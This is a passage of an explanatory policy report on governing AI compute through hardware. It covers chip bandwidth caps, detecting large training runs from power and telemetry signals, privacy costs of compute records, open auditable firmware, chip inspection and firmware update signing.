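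In March 2026 Covenant AI reported a larger run, in which volunteers trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. The model is almost exactly the size of the one in the example above, and home and office internet connections are usually slower than 1 GB/s. The run used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is about a seventh of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a two-hundredth of 10^26.

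Reinforcement learning is also hard to limit with a bandwidth cap. Much of the computing goes into generating a model's attempts at problems, which separate groups of chips can do without exchanging gradients. They mainly need to send back the attempts and occasionally receive new weights. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released a 32-billion-weight model that it had trained this way on computers around the world.

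None of these runs was close to the scale of the most advanced models. A run on 100,000 chips would need about 390 sets of 256, and the Google study found that quality falls as the number of separate groups rises. Models with trillions of weights also have more data to exchange. The cap would probably still slow a leading developer and raise its costs, but there is no good estimate of how much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop the largest training runs without restricting legitimate scientific computing. It also quotes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which includes Fixed Set among its proposed controls but warns that Fixed Set's "long-term utility is increasingly questionable".

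Tightening the limit enough to seriously slow the run would also hinder ordinary use. At 0.01 GB/s, an exchange every 500 steps would add an average of 28 seconds per step, but loading a 140 GB model into the set would take almost four hours, and serving images or video to many customers would be hard.

### A cap that had to recognise its target

In principle, a chip could run at full speed for permitted work and slow down only for forbidden work. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards it wanted to sell to gamers. It released a card that looked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half, without slowing games. Nvidia said that checks between the card's chip, its firmware and the driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

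Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver without the limit. Miners later found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and by mid-2022 mining software could run at full speed on the limited cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had much purpose.

Ethereum mining should have been fairly easy to recognise, because every miner had to run the same algorithm. AI training has no fixed algorithm, and it uses much of the same arithmetic as running a finished model. A chip could detect patterns in its interconnect traffic, but developers could change those patterns, and the maker would have to keep updating the detector. The Nvidia case is also only a rough guide to how secure a cap on AI chips would be. Nvidia was protecting its supply of gaming cards, and might have built something stronger to keep chips from a foreign military. But a state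 would have more money and better engineers than the miners, who were after modest profits.

### What a fixed cap gives up

A fixed cap that doesn't try to recognise workloads addresses the exceptional access critique better than any of the key-based designs. It also adds almost no code, and a hospital that buys a slower chip knows at purchase what the chip will be able to do in five years.

The weakness of a fixed cap is that it applies equally to every owner of the chip, so a university and a weapons laboratory that buy the same H20 get the same performance. Governments can offer trusted buyers a faster model, but then the restriction depends on keeping that model from untrusted buyers. A smuggler has no reason to steal an H20 when uncapped H100s are available. To deal with smuggling, the maker would have to cap every chip, including those for American developers, who would not accept it.

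A fixed cap also can't be adjusted as technology changes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that experts meet regularly to revise limits on computing, because better training methods make any fixed threshold out of date. Revising a legal limit, however, doesn't change the circuits in chips that are already in data centres. If the original cap was too loose, the only remedy is to stop selling the chip, and if it was too strict, honest customers still have to use the restricted chips they bought.

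CNAS prefers an updatable limit, which it calls "bandwidth bottlenecking". This would restrict fast communication to a certain number of chips without locking in one approach for a whole generation of hardware. CNAS hopes it would allow sales to partly trusted buyers in countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. CNAS also suggests using tamper-resistant limits to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips, so that gaming chips could be exported freely. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would make such features a condition of export, and would tighten controls only on chips that lacked them.

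An updatable limit would again require a signing key. Someone who stole the key could forge an update that removed the limit from every chip that accepted it. They could also reduce the permitted group to a single chip, which would stop any job that needed several. The maker's government could demand the same restriction during a dispute. Each chip would still work alone, so this would not be a complete kill switch, but for the owner of a large data centre the effect might be almost as bad.

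A designer could reduce the danger by fixing the strictest setting at the factory and allowing updates only to loosen the limit. A stolen key could then remove the limit from chips but could not slow anyone down. Customers would have less to fear from the exporter, and the exporter could still correct a cap that turned out to be too strict. But the exporter could not tighten the cap if a new training method made it too weak, a problem that low-communication training has already created.

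## Can large training runs be detected without looking inside them?

A fixed cap slows chips equally, whether a hospital or a weapons laboratory uses them. An alternative is to leave the chips unmodified and watch for outside signs of a very large training run, such as rental records, electricity use and network traffic. This approach needs no stop command and no key to anyone's data. Companies already collect much of this information to bill customers and keep machines running.

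### How big is a large run?

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips that average 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The run needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 30,000 chips, it would take about 96 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the run would draw about 42 megawatts (MW) throughout.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, gives a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That implies each chip runs at about half the speed assumed here. On either estimate, very few customers rent that many chips.

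The power draw is also large by past standards. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. The run in the example would use about a million a day, or 280 times as much. But individual data centres now apply for grid connections of 500 MW to 2,000 MW, according to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). At a site that size, a 42 MW run would use only 2% to 8% of the power.

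### What outsiders can see

The chips in a training run finish each step, exchange results and start the next step together. Their power use looks steady over days but rises and falls in a regular rhythm over seconds, with matching bursts of traffic on the interconnect. Heim and colleagues expect a large run to exchange little data with the internet during training.

AI work consists mostly of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A high share of these operations suggests AI work, but it doesn't distinguish training a model from running a finished one (inference).

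| Signal | Who can see it | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours of use | Cloud provider | What the chips did |
| Power draw | Data centre operator; grid operator for the whole site | Which job used the power |
| Traffic between servers | Data centre operator, or a monitor on the network | Often, whether the job was training or inference |
| Share of multiply-accumulate operations | Anyone who can read the chips' counters | Whether the job was training or inference |
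| Buildings, power lines and heat | Satellites | Individual jobs |

Cloud providers are in the best position to detect large training runs, but their information is incomplete. Customers can't easily falsify the number of chips they rent, because the provider supplies them. It is harder for the provider to read a chip's internal counters when the customer rents a whole machine and controls all its software.

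Grid operators have already noticed power swings caused by AI workloads. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, that showed power swinging about once every 2.5 seconds. The swings first looked like a grid fault but turned out to come from the data centres' workload. This signal may weaken even if no one is trying to hide it. To protect the grid, another utility, Southern Company, limits such swings to 10 MW at the frequencies where this one occurred. Measurements at the grid connection are also ambiguous, since a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical.

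Chaudhary and colleagues propose a way to detect a single job running at several sites. Their method compares one-second power readings from different substations and calculates how much of the variation follows a single shared pattern. With three substations, the share is about a third if the loads vary independently and 100% if they move exactly together. It worked on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The method is meant to help grid operators plan their reserves, and an alarm would not show what the shared job was.

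### Where the 95% figure comes from

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the figure as 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training".

The original experiment was narrower than that. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings such as power, temperature and memory use for each chip in 3,430 jobs at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supercomputing centre. Researchers ran and labelled the jobs themselves, and all of them were AI training, according to Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. The classifier had to identify which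 neural network was running, but not to tell training from inference or from a climate simulation.

The 95% figure may also be slightly too high. Many jobs used several chips, and the researchers appear to have split the data by chip instead of by job. If so, the classifier could have been trained on data from one chip and tested on data from another chip in the same job.

Nobody in the experiment was trying to hide anything, either. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers use more varied software and hardware, and that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

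### Tests from 2026

Two newer studies address questions closer to the one a regulator would ask. In one of them, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine models of Nvidia chip. They took nine readings, one second apart, of power, temperature, memory use and other measures from the chip's ordinary monitoring system. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the others.

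Training is recognisable partly because it requires more computation than inference. After the model produces an answer, training works backwards to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer. But a single measurement can be misleading. When Rahman and Tajdari looked only at the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, 101 of 286 set-ups that were not training fell within the range for training. The classifier needed data on how the readings changed over time.

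They then tried 20 kinds of disguise. The classifier averaged 95.2% on kinds it had not seen before, excluding those designed by attackers who had studied it. Against the hardest disguise designed with that knowledge, it caught only 42.6%. All the tests used eight chips or fewer, so they are weak evidence about a run on 30,000. The results also depend on the readings being genuine. An owner who controls the software could replace them with old ones, so the chip would have to sign its readings, as it does for attestation.

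In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, so they did not need the chip's own readings. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they used a classifier trained with the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training runs for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, and at least 98% after they added a rule for that case.

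The owner can't fake these readings with software, but the verifier has to get into the building, attach the probe and probably keep someone on site to guard it. The study covered only one chip, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on other hardware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signals that would remain useful even if neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted.

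### Monitors on the network

Another proposal is to tap the cables that carry data between machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers taps on individual chips very difficult to install and taps between servers or racks more practical, though a tap reveals less the farther it is from the chips.

A monitor that measured only the volume and timing of traffic could look for the regular bursts that training produces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that both training and inference divide work among the chips in a single server, so this method may not work there. The taps in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would log random samples of the data itself. These samples would be stronger evidence, but because they are content, they would need the same protection as the model.

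Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. It is not meant to recognise training, which produces little of that traffic. They are also working on taps for the internal network, which could capture the numbers that chips exchange as they calculate.

### Why 95% accuracy produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a cloud company handles a million jobs a year, and 1,000 of them are training runs that a regulator wants to find. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would catch 950 of the 1,000. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 999,000, or 49,950 jobs, so only about one flag in 54 would be correct.

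Real targets are so rare that a better classifier would still raise mostly false alarms. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be 989 correct alarms and about 30,600 false ones, so 97% of the alarms would be wrong.

A size threshold helps much more. If the company first discards every job that used too few chips for too short a time, the classifier has far fewer innocent jobs to get wrong. In this table, all 1,000 targets are large enough to remain:

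| Jobs checked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (no threshold) | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 2,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The table probably understates false alarms, because the remaining jobs are the ones most like training. If the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent jobs among the 10,000, it would raise 1,800 false alarms, and only 35% of all alarms would be correct. Watching for longer would remove some random errors, but not those caused by jobs that consistently resemble training.

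A classifier may hardly be necessary for runs of 10^26 FLOP. A company with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year to sell, enough for at most 12 runs of that size, so an official could ask each of those customers what they were doing. Heim and colleagues call the underlying method "compute accounting". Multiplying the number of chips by the time and the chip's maximum speed gives an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. A customer who used 500,000 chip-days on chips with a maximum of 10^15 operations a second cannot have done more than 4.3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the job was.

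### What outside signals miss

A threshold works only if the observer can see the whole run. A cloud company can add up a customer's jobs across its own sites, but it doesn't know what the customer rents elsewhere. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says the volume of data and the network addresses involved might expose a run split among several providers, but that detection will be hard unless the providers share information. Low-communication training methods make such runs more practical and their traffic less regular.

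Heim and colleagues' partial answer is that each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If regulators set the threshold just above today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. Few companies have that much capacity to rent out.

Detection is even harder when a developer spreads a run across many small sites it owns. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models a well-funded developer who uses sites of only 16 H100s each, the limit in the strictest proposal it considers. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would fill 1,875 such sites. Each site would draw about 22 kilowatts, which a grid operator would be unlikely to notice, though someone would still have to buy and install all the chips. Harack, Trager and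 colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that splitting a run will reduce efficiency only slightly, and therefore want verification to cover both small and large data centres.

Climate models, molecular simulations and financial calculations can all keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, so they can look like training from the outside. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Gargiulo and Kulp have since tested this kind of detection on one chip, but there is no comparable test for a whole data centre.

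Inference usually has a less regular pattern than training because it follows customers' requests. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), it should also cause smaller power swings, since fewer servers have to work in step. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because generating the model's attempts at problems is inference, and only updating its weights is training. Neither of the 2026 classifier studies lists reinforcement learning of language models among its ordinary training workloads, although it now uses a large share of developers' computing. A classifier might label most of the chips in such a run as inference, and a regulator who counted only the rest would greatly underestimate the run's size.

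Privately owned clusters are the largest gap, because a developer that owns its data centre is also the "cloud provider" that is supposed to report suspicious jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and sending in inspectors. Grid operators and satellites can still provide independent evidence, though a site with its own generators may use little grid power. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre, but according to Harack and colleagues, satellites and other methods that don't need a country's cooperation show only roughly what it is doing.

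### The comparison with phone records

Phone metadata records who called whom, when and for how long. It contains none of the conversation that Clipper was built to expose, but it can reveal a great deal about a person's life. Records of computing can similarly reveal a company's plans and sales. A competitor who learned that a company had kept 30,000 chips busy for 96 days and then stopped could guess that a new model was nearly ready. A sudden rise in inference would suggest that a product was selling well. An investor or a foreign intelligence service would value either fact.

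More detailed readings can reveal more than business plans. Weiss and colleagues' classifier could identify a customer's type of neural network from power, temperature and memory use. That is useful to a regulator, but it is also the kind of leak customers fear. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and have reconstructed users' text from traces of how some language models divide up their work. An observer who intends to collect "no content" may therefore still collect readings that someone could use to work out the content.

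As with attestation, governments could also find new uses for the records. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a law about business records. Congress ended the programme in 2015. A government that began by looking for runs above 10^26 FLOP could later use the same records to investigate a company's taxes, or to find out which foreign firms were catching up. It may not need a new law to do this. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

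A thief would still gain less from detection data than from exceptional access. A stolen archive of power readings would expose past activity, as a stolen escrow key would, but it wouldn't let the thief open other data or interfere with a chip. Cloud companies already hold much of this information, but sending it to a regulator would create another copy that could be stolen.

### How to collect less

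The simplest safeguard is to report customers only when they approach the threshold, so most would never appear in a report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at code or data. In the example above, a warning at 50% would come after about 1.45 million chip-days.

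The company could also handle the next step itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers who rent enough chips for a very large run declare what they intend to do. The company would check the declaration with a classifier, and would investigate further if the result was uncertain or contradicted the declaration. The regulator wouldn't need the raw readings. But the company would have to be willing to report a valuable customer, and this doesn't help with developers who own their chips.

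A verifier that takes measurements can take less detailed ones. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the electrical current 10 million times a second, but their classifier did almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second, although their readings came from the chip's own counters. Slower sampling should make it harder to recover a model or a user's text, but neither study tested how much protection it gives. On a network, the verifier can receive hashes instead of content, as it does with Cankaya and colleagues' device.

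False alarms limit how much privacy these designs can provide. Each of the 49,950 customers wrongly flagged in the example would have to explain their work, and some might have to show their code to clear themselves. A cruder measurement reveals less about everyone at first, but if it also causes more false alarms, more innocent customers will be inspected more closely.

Runs split among providers create a similar conflict, because detecting them means combining records that companies would prefer to keep apart. Suppose a customer uses 1.0 million chip-days at one provider, 1.1 million at another and 0.9 million at a third. Only the total of 3.0 million exceeds the 2.9 million needed for 10^26 FLOP. Providers can use cryptographic methods to add these numbers and reveal only whether the total is over the limit. Heim and colleagues call for a privacy-preserving exchange of this kind, but the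 providers would first have to establish that one customer holds all three accounts, which may have been opened through different shell companies.

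## Does open, auditable firmware remove the need to trust the maker?

One objection to exceptional access is that outsiders can't properly test a mechanism that works in secret. AI chips already have this problem, as the Chinese regulator's suspicions about the H20 showed. If Nvidia published the firmware and the design of the circuits that run it, anyone could look for a backdoor. Clipper's cipher was classified, so the public had to rely on a few outside experts the government invited to review it.

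Publishing the design helps only if competent people read it and the buyer's chip matches it, and the second condition is harder to meet.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two projects publish the firmware and complete logical design for a root of trust, the part of a chip that checks everything else. The logical design is hardware code, which describes the circuits in text. Engineers produce the physical layout from this code.

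OpenTitan is a separate security chip that checks, when a device powers up, whether the code about to run has a valid signature. The non-profit lowRISC maintains the design, and the chipmaker Nuvoton manufactures the chip. More than 40,000 automated tests run on the design every night. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to install it in its data centres later in the year. A version called Darjeeling is meant to be built into larger chips, and OpenTitan's timeline records that the chip company Rivos sent it for manufacture in October 2025.

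Caliptra is a block that designers build into a processor. According to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of the area of a chip like the H20. In its basic form, Caliptra stores and signs hashes for attestation. The other circuits send it these hashes of the firmware and settings they are about to use, but Caliptra does not control the rest of the processor at boot. Version 2.0 added an optional subsystem that can also check updates and recover from corrupted firmware.

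Anyone can contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip without paying. But CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of conference slides, explains that a committee of the four founding companies (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. All four companies are American, so a Chinese buyer can read the design but has no representative on the committee that changes it.

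Caliptra is mostly found in data-centre equipment. The 2025 specification lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server processors. Google names it as a component of its server security architecture, and Axiado sells server-control chips that contain it. Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, reported "widespread adoption" in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, but named no products.

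### What stays closed in an AI chip

Nvidia helps govern Caliptra, but the security system in its H100 is proprietary. Google (2025) said its Ironwood AI chip has an integrated root of trust but did not say whether it is Caliptra.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed outside study of an Nvidia chip's security, shows how little is public. The only open-source component of the H100's confidential computing system was the kernel module, which is driver software that runs on the host computer. The chip's security processors are closed and run firmware that Nvidia signs. Gu and colleagues had to work out the design from patents, talks and experiments. They could not establish which of two processors produces the attestation reports, because the patents pointed to one and a presentation to the other. Users have to trust both processors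 anyway, so this did not change the security analysis. But a government deciding whether to rely on the reports would probably want to know which processor produces them.

Adding Caliptra, an open root of trust, to such a chip would solve only part of the problem. Caliptra can reliably report the hash of a closed firmware file, so the buyer can confirm that the file is the one Nvidia released, but the hash doesn't show what the firmware does.

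Makers are unlikely to publish everything about an AI chip, because its design is among their most valuable secrets. Petrie and Aarne see this as an argument for a separate guarantee processor, which would be small and simple enough to publish without revealing how the AI chip works.

### Why rival states would need an open design

The flexHEG proposals call for the most openness because they are meant for countries that don't trust each other. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that commercial security chips would be good enough, because makers hurry to release products before their competitors and buyers are poorly equipped to judge a chip's security. Aarne and Petrie would prefer components from non-profit, open-source projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and the seL4 operating system kernel.

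Publishing a design also shows attackers how it works. Aarne and Petrie answer that the most dangerous attackers would be the participating states, which would know the details in any case. Secrecy would mainly hide the design from independent researchers who might find and report flaws.

They also acknowledge that a published design can hide a weakness, citing two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, in which the NSA has been suspected of planting flaws. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency published in full in 2006. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the standard could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Nobody could tell from the published text whether they had done so. The agency withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the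 suspicion.

DES shows the opposite problem. In the 1970s, the NSA helped change some of the cipher's internal tables without explaining why, and critics suspected a backdoor. Researchers later found that the changed tables protected DES against a kind of attack that was not publicly known when the changes were made. In both cases, reviewers had the whole design but not the reasons behind it.

Aarne and Petrie therefore want the designers to justify every choice to reviewers from the rival states. If some states still rejected an existing design, the parties could develop a new one together.

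States that could not cooperate that closely might each build a processor to the same specification and put both in every device. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so neither side could use a hidden function in its own processor without the other processor blocking it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the security hardware's share of the device's cost from about 5% to 10%. Other countries could also rely on the device if they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

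### From source code to a signed binary

A sceptical buyer can start by reviewing the chip's source code, which can reveal mistakes and suspicious functions, but nobody can be sure a review has found them all. In 2024, an engineer investigating slow logins discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used open-source compression tool. A contributor had planted it after spending about two years earning the project's trust. The contributor hid part of the code in test files and put the script that activated it only in the packaged release, so a reader of the main code repository would have missed it.

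The next step is to confirm that the firmware file comes from the published code. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a processor can run, often add details such as the time and folder names, so two people who compile the same code can get different files. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who uses the same source and tools gets an identical file and can compare its hash with that of the maker's release.

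This check would catch an attack like the 2020 one on the software company SolarWinds. Intruders altered its product during the build, and the company then signed and distributed the altered version to about 18,000 customers. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that SolarWinds had approved the file. Reproducible builds can still miss tampering if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it compiled, including new versions of itself. Building with two unrelated compilers makes such a backdoor much harder to hide.

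Attestation lets the buyer check whether the chip is running the open firmware by comparing the hash the chip reports with the hash of their own build. But the chip produces that report itself, so a chip whose circuits were altered during manufacture could report the expected hash whatever firmware it was running.

A maker could also sign a special version for one customer, as the FBI wanted Apple to do in 2016, and researchers who review the public release would never see it. In a proposal on the CHIPS Alliance (2026) list of talks for an October conference, engineers from Microsoft and KonaSense suggest recording every package of server-control firmware in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. A device would then prove at boot that each of its packages appears in the log. A special version would either fail that check or appear in the public log.

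### From published design to finished chip

Hardware has no real equivalent of a reproducible build. Engineers use commercial software to turn the published hardware code into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire. The layout includes the factory's own components, which it supplies under confidentiality agreements. Caliptra's specification explicitly excludes these components, along with analogue circuits, physical defences against tampering, and the testing and set-up that follow manufacture. Two companies can therefore build the same Caliptra code into chips with very different layouts, and an outsider cannot recreate either layout.

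An auditor with access to the layout can use software to check that its logic matches the published code. But the maker has to agree to this, and the auditor would probably have to keep the layout secret. Most buyers would have to trust the auditor instead of the maker.

Then someone has to check that the factory built what the layout shows. Testing the finished chip helps, but is not enough. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes attacking production chips with lasers and electromagnetic pulses, and measuring their signals to look for leaked keys. Other laboratories can repeat the work because the test tools are open source. These tests measure how well a chip resists attack, but they don't compare it with its published design, so a chip with a hidden function that waits for a secret message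 could pass all of them.

### Taking chips apart

Inspectors can compare a chip with its layout by removing the chip from its package, grinding or etching away the layers, and photographing the circuits with an electron microscope. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Ruhr University Bochum, tested how well this works on four chips. One team changed the design files in 40 places, and another team compared the files with the chips. The second team found 37 of the changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, made with a 28-nanometre process. The H100's process is several generations newer, so its circuits should be considerably harder to check.

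In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could weaken a chip's random number generator without moving or adding components or altering the wiring, by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. A year later, other researchers showed that inspectors could find such changes with an electron microscope, but only by looking for them deliberately.

Non-destructive methods would let buyers check the chips they intend to use. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, which the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang used in 2023 to photograph the circuits of chips already mounted on a board. The method works only if the package leaves the back of the chip exposed. It shows the size and position of large blocks, such as memory, so it might reveal an extra processor but not a few altered transistors.

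X-rays can show much more. In 2019, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used X-rays from a particle accelerator to image part of a modern chip in three dimensions, resolving details of about 19 nanometres in a patch 40 micrometres across. A chip the size of the H20 would need about 650,000 such patches, which would take almost 1,800 years at one patch a day. Caliptra would need only about 200, which would take less than seven months. A small trusted part is therefore easier to inspect as well as to read, provided that the rest of the chip cannot interfere with it.

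Petrie and Aarne also suggest making inspection easier by running the rules on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Its regular structure should make alterations easier to spot. The factory also can't know where each circuit will end up, so it would struggle to put a backdoor in the right place.

### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

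Inspectors can't take apart every chip, so they would take a random sample. Suppose a factory has secretly altered 1% of a large batch. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all normal is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspecting 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the chips were H20s, the sample would cost about $3.6 million, not counting the laboratory work, based on the price of roughly $12,000 each implied by the Chinese orders described earlier.

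Imaging errors make little difference if they are random. If inspectors recognised an altered chip 92.5% of the time, the rate at which Puschner's team found changes, the probability of finding at least one altered chip would fall only to about 94%. But if the method always missed that kind of alteration, inspecting more chips would not help.

Sampling is also much less useful when only a few chips are altered. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one chip in every 1,000. If an attacker had altered 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, but with 100 altered chips the chance would be less than 10%. Sampling is therefore a strong defence against a developer hiding a very large training run, who would need thousands of altered chips, but a weak one against a spy trying to steal a model, who might need only one. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning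 chips to customers at random, so that someone who arranged an altered batch could not count on buying all of it.

These calculations hold only if inspectors know what an unaltered chip looks like. If the maker put the alteration in the layout, every chip would contain it. The 300 samples would match each other and the maker's files, and inspectors would find nothing. Inspectors need a reference that they have checked against the published design, and that check requires access to the confidential layout.

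Aarne and Petrie also recommend watching the factory. They propose cameras, on-site representatives of each bloc, and machines that need an international body's approval to produce a different design. These measures would make secret changes much harder, but they would also require a maker and its government to let foreign inspectors into one of the world's most closely guarded industries.

### What can a proof about the code show?

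Formal verification replaces part of the human review with a mathematical proof that code has a stated property. A small, trusted program checks every step, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Until recently, this took too much work for most software. The proof for the seL4 kernel, which has about 9,000 lines of code, took 20 person-years.

That proof shows that the kernel's code meets its specification. AI models can now write some machine-checked proofs, which reduces the human labour, and firmware that checks a licence or replies to a ping needs far less code than a typical operating system. It may therefore become realistic to require proofs for each new release of such firmware instead of relying on occasional audits.

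A proof covers only the property chosen for it. For example, firmware proven never to crash with a memory error could still accept every licence, including forged ones. A better property to prove would be that the chip adds to its allowance only when a licence has a valid signature from the regulator and a new number. Someone has to think of each requirement and write it down precisely, and "contains no backdoor" is too vague to prove. If the specification includes a remote off command, a proof that the firmware meets the specification would confirm that the command works.

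Proofs about code also usually assume that the hardware follows its instructions. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. This attack can work even if the source code has been proven correct, though designers can make it harder by repeating the check. The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, a gap that researchers later closed for some processors.

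Outsiders benefit from formal verification only if they can see what was proved. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security code on its chips' internal processors. That probably makes the chips safer, but a foreign buyer can't examine the code or the property that was proved. The same AI tools can search published code for flaws, which gives an advantage to whichever side runs them first.

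### Who may sign the next version?

Open firmware lets a buyer check what a mechanism can do today, but it does not determine who may sign the next version. A buyer might verify every line of a release that contains only a location check, then receive an update a year later that adds a licence requirement. If the source is public, the buyer can see the change, but that does not give them the power to refuse it.

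OpenTitan deals with this for ordinary customers through "ownership transfer", which lets a buyer take control of which code the chip accepts. Google says this reduces the need for a second signature and puts owners in full control of their own updates. A chip meant to enforce export controls could not offer the same freedom, because a smuggler would sign firmware without the controls.

Caliptra's specification describes a compromise in which both the maker and the owner must sign firmware. The owner could not remove a licence check without the maker's signature, and the maker could not add an off command without the owner's. But the right to refuse updates gives the owner little protection if the chip stops working without the latest one, as it would under CNAS's security module.

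The first flexHEG design has this problem because it would also block chips that miss a regular update, perhaps every three months. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests that every chip could permanently accept one baseline firmware version, which might only limit cluster size. Owners could compile that version themselves, check it once and return to it if they objected to later rules. The signatories could not withdraw the baseline, but they could not repair it either, so attackers could exploit any flaw in it for as long as the chips were in use.

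## What do layered mechanisms cost in complexity and lost availability?

Most of the designs described so far could work alone, but a government that wanted reliable enforcement would probably combine several. A licence needs a meter, for example, and a meter is weak evidence if the owner can open the chip and alter it. Abelson and colleagues' objection about complexity then applies again, because engineers would have to check every pair of layers for unexpected interactions, and six layers make 15 pairs.

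The danger of key escrow was that a failure would expose data. If the Clipper agencies had lost every key, wiretaps would have stopped working but phone calls would have continued. A licence check can "fail shut", meaning the chip stops when the check goes wrong. This creates a new risk of lost availability, or time when an honest owner can't use the chip.

### What each layer adds

| Layer | Added to the chip | Servers and organisations | Depends on |
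|---|---|---|---|
| Update channel | Signature check; record of the oldest version allowed | Maker's signing and distribution systems | Root of trust |
| Meter | Counters that the owner can't reset; memory that survives a power cut | An auditor, if the meter reports its readings | Firmware |
| Licence check | Licence reader; record of used licences; a way to stop the chip | Regulator's application and signing systems | Meter, firmware |
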